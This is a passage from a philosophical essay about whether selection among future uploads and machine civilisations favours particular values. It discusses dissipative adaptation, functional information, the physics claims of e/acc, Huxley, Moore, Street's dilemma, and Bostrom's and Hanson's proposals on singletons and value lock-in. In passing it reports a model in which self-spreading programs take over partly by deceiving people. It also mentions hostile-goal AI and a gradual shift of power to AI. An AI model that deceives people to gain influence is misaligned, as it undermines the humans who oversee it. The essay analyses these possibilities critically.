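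However, the formula compares a path only with its own reversal, so it doesn't show that paths that dissipate more are more likely. Suppose some particles have a 10% chance of moving into arrangement B in the next second, giving off 3*kT* of heat, and a 0.01% chance of moving into arrangement C, giving off 10*kT*. The chance of reversal is 0.5% for B and less than a millionth of 1% for C. These numbers satisfy the formula, yet the particles are a thousand times more likely to move into B, which dissipates less.

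In *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), simulated particles that use energy to move formed either stripes, which dissipate a lot of energy, or groups of three, which dissipate little. To get one result reliably, the researchers had to artificially favour runs with high or low dissipation. Dissipative adaptation may well explain how some driven matter becomes organised, but it does not show that matter in general moves towards greater dissipation.

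For the same reason, we cannot use it to predict whether a civilisation will save its energy. That depends on how easily something can release the energy, and the civilisation may be able to keep that difficult for a long time.

### Increasing functional information

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong et al., 2023) proposes a law meant to cover minerals and stars as well as life. It argues that in each case components can combine in many ways, and some combinations last or spread because of what they do. The proposed law is that the functional information of such a system increases when the system undergoes selection for a function.

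Functional information measures how rare it is to perform a function at least as well as a given example. If one RNA molecule in 1,000 can bind a target that well, the functional information is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If only one in a million can, it is about 20 bits. Quanta Magazine describes simulations from 2007 by Robert Hazen and Jack Szostak in which functional information rose as algorithms evolved to carry out computations.

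The encyclopedia article *Functional information* points out that functional information has no meaning until someone specifies the function. A river that wears down a stone arrowhead reduces the stone's functional information as a cutting tool and increases it as a smooth pebble. Even under selection, functional information can fall for one function while it rises for another, as in fish that have lost their sight in dark caves while adapting in other ways.

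Wong and colleagues narrow the choice to three basic sources of selection: lasting unchanged, lasting through continuous activity, and generating novelty. A sealed fuel store might score highly on the first and badly on the other two. The civilisation that saves its fuel could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on which function a researcher measures.

### Lasting without reproducing

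Persistence is the simplest of these functions, and some biologists and philosophers think it is enough for natural selection. W. Ford Doolittle came to this view through the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable. Life as a whole does not reproduce, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle considers extending those conditions to include differences in how long things last. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) criticises parts of his theory and cites earlier work by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard on this "selection by survival".

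Selection for persistence could apply to machine civilisations that last for a billion years and never reproduce. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. Half are careless, with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any million years, and half are careful, with a 0.1% chance. After a billion years, about 184 of the careful ones would remain and probably none of the careless ones. The survivors would then probably all be careful, even though none had reproduced.

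A single civilisation that kept collapsing and reorganising could go through a similar process, which biologists call sequential selection. If half its constitutions lasted 100 years and half lasted 10,000, it would spend 99% of its time under the more durable kind.

However, selection by survival alone can produce very little design. Picking one survivor from 1,000 civilisations supplies about ten bits of selection, far less than a complex design needs, and no new variants replace the losers. A civilisation could redesign itself to last longer, but those improvements would come from its planning rather than selection.

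We can also infer little about a civilisation's values from its survival. Survival rules out values that lead a civilisation to destroy itself or stop making repairs, but almost any long-term aim gives it a reason to keep its machines working, just as it gives settlers a reason to expand. The 184 survivors in the example are all careful, but they could have almost any aim. Bennett and colleagues make the related point that the incentives to save energy are the same for galaxy-sized art projects as for computing.

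It may be unclear what has survived. A civilisation that keeps its machines but gradually replaces all its values has persisted as a physical system, but its original aims are gone. Judged by persistence alone, a civilisation that saves its energy is also no more successful than one that uses its energy steadily and lasts just as long.

### The physics in effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours unrestrained technological growth. Two of its pseudonymous founders, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), base it on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They cite England and claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available for work, and converts it into more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, intelligence as a faster form of it, and capitalism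 as a form of intelligence. Their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, which need not be biological.

The word "exponentially" presumably refers to the *e*<sup>*Q*/*kT*</sup> in the formula above. But that factor only compares how likely a process is with how likely its reversal is, so it doesn't show that the process is more likely than a different future. The simulated particles that settled into groups of three were just as consistent with the physics as those that formed stripes.

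The notes also describe matter converting free energy into entropy in some places and civilisations converting it into "utility" in others, but these are different quantities. A forest fire turns the free energy in wood into heat within hours, far faster than the animals and fungi that feed on it, without increasing intelligence. So even if the universe favoured faster entropy production, it would not necessarily favour smarter civilisations.

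Jezos and bayeslord add that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They give no calculation for this, and England's formula has no term for consciousness. Bostrom worried that competition might favour unconscious systems because they worked more efficiently.

Their case for free markets relies on Fisher's theorem, which they take to show that more variation means faster adaptation. But the theorem concerns only variation in fitness and does not guarantee that average fitness will rise. Higher fitness also need not benefit people. In Ely and Szentes's market, variation lets in the machines that leave people with nothing to consume.

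The second law of thermodynamics gives the universe a direction, since total entropy does not fall, but it does not determine how fast entropy rises. The hydrogen in the oceans could release enormous amounts of energy through fusion, yet it has remained unfused for billions of years. A civilisation would break no physical law by storing its fuel for a trillion years, and a universe of burnt-out stars satisfies the second law as well as one full of intelligent machines. Even if physics did favour growth, that would not settle whether anyone had a reason to promote it.

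## Whether to accept, steer or end selection

Selection gives no more guidance than physics about what people should promote. Inclusive fitness helps explain why people love their children, but learning this does not by itself give anyone a reason to have more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that a moral philosopher who asks where morality comes from is more likely to want a justification than a scientific explanation.

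### From "more evolved" to "better"

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley spent thirty years arguing that humans are part of nature, but in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) he denied that nature could teach them how to behave. He thought that immoral feelings had evolved as well as moral ones, so a thief follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how people came to have both tendencies, but it gives them no new reason to prefer one to the other.

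Huxley blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". If the climate became cold enough, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made the objection more precise in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His main example was Herbert Spencer, who often wrote as if showing that conduct was more evolved also showed that it was better. Moore allowed that evolution might have brought progress. But anyone defending that claim must first work out what is good, and Moore thought the theory of evolution would then have little to add.

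By Spencer's own standard, more life is better as long as it contains more pleasure than pain. Moore replied that if only pleasure matters, a smaller amount of life can be better than a larger one. For example, 100 people with a surplus of 50 units of pleasure each have 5,000 units in total, while 1,000 people with a surplus of 1 unit each have only 1,000.

The same objection applies to any successor objective, meaning any quantity that selection might favour among post-biological agents. In Harris's model, the programs with the highest lineage exponent usually take over, but they may do so partly by deceiving people. Bostrom gives the simpler example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

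Bostrom thinks that evolution's progress so far, from single cells to creatures with language and science, is a weaker reason to accept whatever selection produces than it looks. Suppose life arises on 1,000 planets and dies out on 999 of them before anyone can think about its history. The only people able to examine the record live on the remaining planet, so they will find a history of progress however badly evolution usually turns out.

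### Values that do not reproduce

*On Evolved Values* makes the best argument for taking fitness seriously, without claiming that fitness is good. Hanson accepts that people may pursue their current values with whatever resources they can get, but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. In his view, they give the future less weight than people who concentrate on reproduction do.

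Suppose half of a population protects wild forests, and this takes so much time that their numbers grow 10% less per generation than everyone else's. After 20 generations, forest protectors make up only 11% of the population. If they had put a little less effort into forests and more into raising or recruiting successors, there might have been more forest in the end.

This gives someone who cares about forests in the distant future a reason to pass on her values, but not a reason to care about descendants instead. She wants influence over the future so that she can protect forests. If she changed herself to want only descendants, her family might do better, but she would no longer be trying to protect forests.

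### Street's dilemma

A person may wonder whether she is right to value what she does, given how much selection influenced what humans care about. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this question is especially hard for realists about value. Realists, in her sense, hold that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. On this view, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone who thought it over approved of it.

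Street starts from the premise that selection has had an enormous influence on human values. People almost everywhere judge that they should look after their own children and return favours. They could instead have judged that they should harm anyone who helps them, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Street thinks selection acted on simpler feelings, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these feelings then influenced people's judgements. She doesn't think people inherit the judgements themselves through their genes. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might have felt a strong urge to kill other men's children, and human ethics would probably look very different.

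Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, evolved judgements could match those truths only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda when only the wind and tides steer it. Most of our value judgements would then probably be wrong. Street argues that careful reflection does not solve the problem, because people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced.

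Realists could say instead that selection led people towards the truth, as it led them to notice fires and predators. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has a better rival. On the rival explanation, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because the judgement led them to provide that care, whether or not it was true. By contrast, noticing fires helped because there were real fires that could burn anyone who overlooked them. The rival explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. Realists can hardly say that this tendency evolved because outsiders deserve worse treatment.

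Street concludes that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. This antirealist view still allows value judgements to be mistaken. On one version, a man who looks down on outsiders is wrong if he would give up that judgement after weighing it against everything else he values.

### Replies to the dilemma

Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, warns that philosophers use the term "evolutionary debunking" for importantly different arguments. Street, for instance, thinks many ordinary value judgements are true and objects to the realist account of what makes them true. Her argument therefore does not support the claim that parental love is an illusion because it evolved.

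Critics doubt Street's first premise, about how selection shaped morality. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about her evolutionary hypotheses and those of another philosopher, Richard Joyce. Street admits that hers are speculative. The evidence on particular values seems to support the premise more strongly for love of relatives than for impartial concern or devotion to ideals. If so, her dilemma applies to fewer judgements than she thinks, but they include some of the most basic, such as that our children's lives matter.

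Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Realists could make the account easier to believe by identifying goodness with something in nature, such as whatever helps a group to cooperate. People who could recognise what helped their group might well have had more surviving children. Street answers that realists would still have to explain why goodness consists in cooperation and not, for example, in conquest. If the answer depends on human attitudes, the view is no longer realist, and if it does not, realists have to explain how evolved creatures came to know it.

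Other realists accept that selection did not favour judgements for being true, but deny that only luck could have made them true. They argue that selection led people to value whatever helped them survive, so if survival is good, many of their judgements are true.

Critics object that this reply assumes that survival is good, which selection would have led people to believe whether or not it is true. Realists can answer that every inquiry has to start from some assumption, and that people also rely on their senses to check their senses. This makes their position consistent, but an intelligent species descended from lions could defend its values in the same way. It could assume that killing a rival's young is good and conclude that selection had led it to the truth, so realists cannot use this reply to show which species is right.

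Pain seems a hard case for Street because it appears to be bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She points to patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If the sensation is no longer bad for them, its badness must have depended on their minding it. Realists could agree and say they meant only that value is independent of people's judgements. On that view, agony is bad even for someone who believes on philosophical grounds that it is not.

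### Whether the dilemma would return

Street says that her dilemma arises for any cause that meets two conditions, so it does not depend on Darwin's theory. The cause must influence people's values so widely that most of their judgements would be suspect if the influence were distorting, and the best scientific explanation of those values must not need to assume that they are true.

Selection among uploads could meet both conditions. Suppose uploads that consider rest shameful outcompete all others, until every upload considers it shameful. The judgement spread because it made uploads work more, and this explanation holds whether or not rest is shameful. A realist among these uploads would face Street's dilemma again. If people had instead deliberately given the uploads this judgement, the explanation would lead back to those people's values, which selection had also influenced.

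An antirealist could say that these uploads have reason to avoid rest, if their judgement survives their own reflection, and that people today have reason to prevent such a world. So Street's argument does not show whether to let the process run. But if the argument is right, nobody can count on selection to lead future minds towards values that are correct independently of what anyone thinks.

### Changing the conditions

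Huxley wanted societies to combat the struggle for existence. He thought they make moral progress by doing so, through laws and customs that restrain the strong and help as many people as possible to survive. The writer Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humans might lose such a fight.

Huxley gave a more practical model in *Evolution and Ethics: Prolegomena* (1894). A gardener limits the number of plants so that they don't compete for space, protects them from frost and keeps the varieties he likes, which is how wild kale became cabbage. Selection continues in the garden, but the gardener decides which traits it favours. If he stopped work, weeds would take over within a century or two.

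Huxley imagined a wise administrator running a colony in the same way until it ran out of room. The administrator would then have to decide who could have children, and even who could live. Huxley thought nobody was intelligent enough to make such choices. He doubted that even the best judge of character could pick out the future good citizens from a hundred children under fourteen. He also thought that people who got used to making such choices would lose the sympathy that holds a society together.

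Bostrom considers the gardener's two methods, keeping out unwanted kinds and changing the conditions for the rest. Keeping out uploads that do nothing but work, or systems that are not conscious, would be hard because even perfect copies could change later. Preventing such changes might require a society that bans experiments, enhancements and reorganisation. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

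Prevention would also fail if some of the first uploads were already willing to copy themselves freely and give up their leisure to do it. Bostrom thinks some surely would be, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. He would still use prevention against specific dangers, for example by banning powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Bostrom puts more hope in changing what selection rewards. Laws and institutions already help to determine who is fit, as farm subsidies help to determine which crops spread, so changing the rewards need not mean propping up the unfit. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their thinking to specialised software, but it would lose the benefits of outsourcing where they are greatest. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the qualities we value.

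Suppose 90% of uploads only work and would grow in number by 2% a year, while the other 10% have hobbies and would grow by 1%. A tax slows the first group's growth to 1.9%, and a subsidy passes the resources to the second. If those resources support as many new uploads in either group, the second group's growth rises by 0.9 percentage points, to 1.9%, because it is a ninth the size of the first. Its share then stays at 10%. The uploads that only work do not have to disappear, and what they produce may benefit the others.

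### Whether people could pay for this themselves

People who valued hobbies could spend their own money on them, as they do now. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, partly because property rights may not hold. More productive agents could rob the others, or influence governments to pass laws that favour them.

People could gradually lose influence over lawmaking even if they kept all their formal rights. This could happen if companies handed more and more decisions to AI, as Hendrycks expects, and wealth and then political influence also shifted to AI. Supporters of a tax like Bostrom's would therefore need to pass it while they still had enough influence.

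Uploads with hobbies could also lose interest in them, so the group could shrink even without theft.

Finally, the survival of people who enjoy life may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they pay. Suppose a gift of 100 units to a conservation fund gives each of a million people 0.001 units of benefit. The total benefit is 1,000 units, but the giver gets back only 0.001, so the fund may stay empty even though everyone would be better off if they all gave.

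### Why Bostrom thinks a local power would fail

A country could introduce such taxes and subsidies on its own, but Bostrom thinks selection would then act between countries. In the earlier example, the country with the tax grows by 1.9% a year, while a rival where every upload does nothing but work grows by 2%. If the two start at the same size, the rival is 1.6 times as large after 500 years and about 135 times as large after 5,000. The country might foresee this and abandon its policy long before it fell behind.

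Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside rivals to punish it for choosing something other than maximum output. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It could keep control of distant settlements by sending out only settlers who wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on to their descendants.

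A war might also end in a singleton. Future agents might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, and rival alliances would then bargain for supporters. Some agents with human interests could join the winning side on terms that protected them forever. Bostrom thinks agreeing on a singleton without the war would be safer and use fewer resources.

Bostrom's argument against local powers depends on them spending resources on what they value as they go along. A power as patient as the settlers Shulman and Christiano describe could delay that spending and keep up with its rivals. And if defence takes as few resources as Hanson assumes, a small country that fell far behind could still live by its own values at home. Bostrom's argument therefore gives more reason to think that a local power would lose its share of the future than that it would lose everything.

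### Decay

Hanson thinks the only sure way to prevent descendants from coming to value mainly descendants is to stop or nearly stop evolution. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving. He thinks a civilisation that stops changing in a changing universe runs a serious risk of decay. It might keep its old values but do less and less with them, and he does not think preserving those values justifies these drawbacks.

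Hanson does not say how likely this decay is or how it would happen. The objection also applies more clearly to a fossilised society than to the one Bostrom wants, since a singleton could permit new ideas and ways of living and step in only when one threatened its constitution. But a world government that became lazy or corrupt would have no competitor to replace it. Inattentive companies can go bankrupt and countries can lose wars, whereas a singleton would have to notice and correct its own decline.

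### Value lock-in

A singleton that did not decay could be worse if its values were mistaken, because it could fix them so firmly that later generations could not change them, which is called value lock-in. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he treats what to promote today as a separate question from his argument.

Huxley's essay shows how a thoughtful person could make a terrible mistake permanent. His model colony is an English settlement in a place like Tasmania, and its ideal administrator begins by wiping out or driving away the native rivals, including the people. Huxley later objects to killing weak or sick colonists, but not to this first step. If someone had made the values of educated Englishmen permanent in 1894, that blind spot might have lasted too.

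The methods that protect good values from drift would protect bad ones equally well. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could raise its standards for checking new settlers as technology improved, so that the chance of disobedience kept falling. If the first generation has a 1% chance of abandoning the basic laws, and that chance halves with every generation, there is a 98% chance that no generation ever abandons them. If the chance stayed at 1%, the laws would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and almost no chance of lasting 1,000.

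One compromise is for a singleton to protect people's freedom to argue, experiment and change its laws, without deciding what they should ultimately value. Bostrom suggests a version of this for individuals. Before modifying its mind, an upload could give a trusted copy the power to reverse the change if the copy judged it a mistake. But the copy would judge by the old values, so it might also undo a real improvement. A society that allowed more revision would be more likely to correct its mistakes, but it would also give selection more differences to act on.

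### If selection ends

Values could still change if selection ended. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero if agents with different values leave the same number of copies on average. The transmission term could still be large, for example if a government edited the values of every upload overnight. But there would be no successor to inclusive fitness, because selection would no longer favour one quantity over another.

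The future would then depend mainly on the aims of whoever held power. They might want great art, universal obedience or vast numbers of paperclips, and nobody could predict which from evolutionary theory alone.

Earlier selection would still affect who gained that power. If a singleton formed after a long contest between uploads or machines, its rulers would probably have the values that had helped them win, such as ruthlessness or a willingness to give up leisure. If it formed early, its values would be closer to the values people have now, including any mistakes they had not yet noticed.
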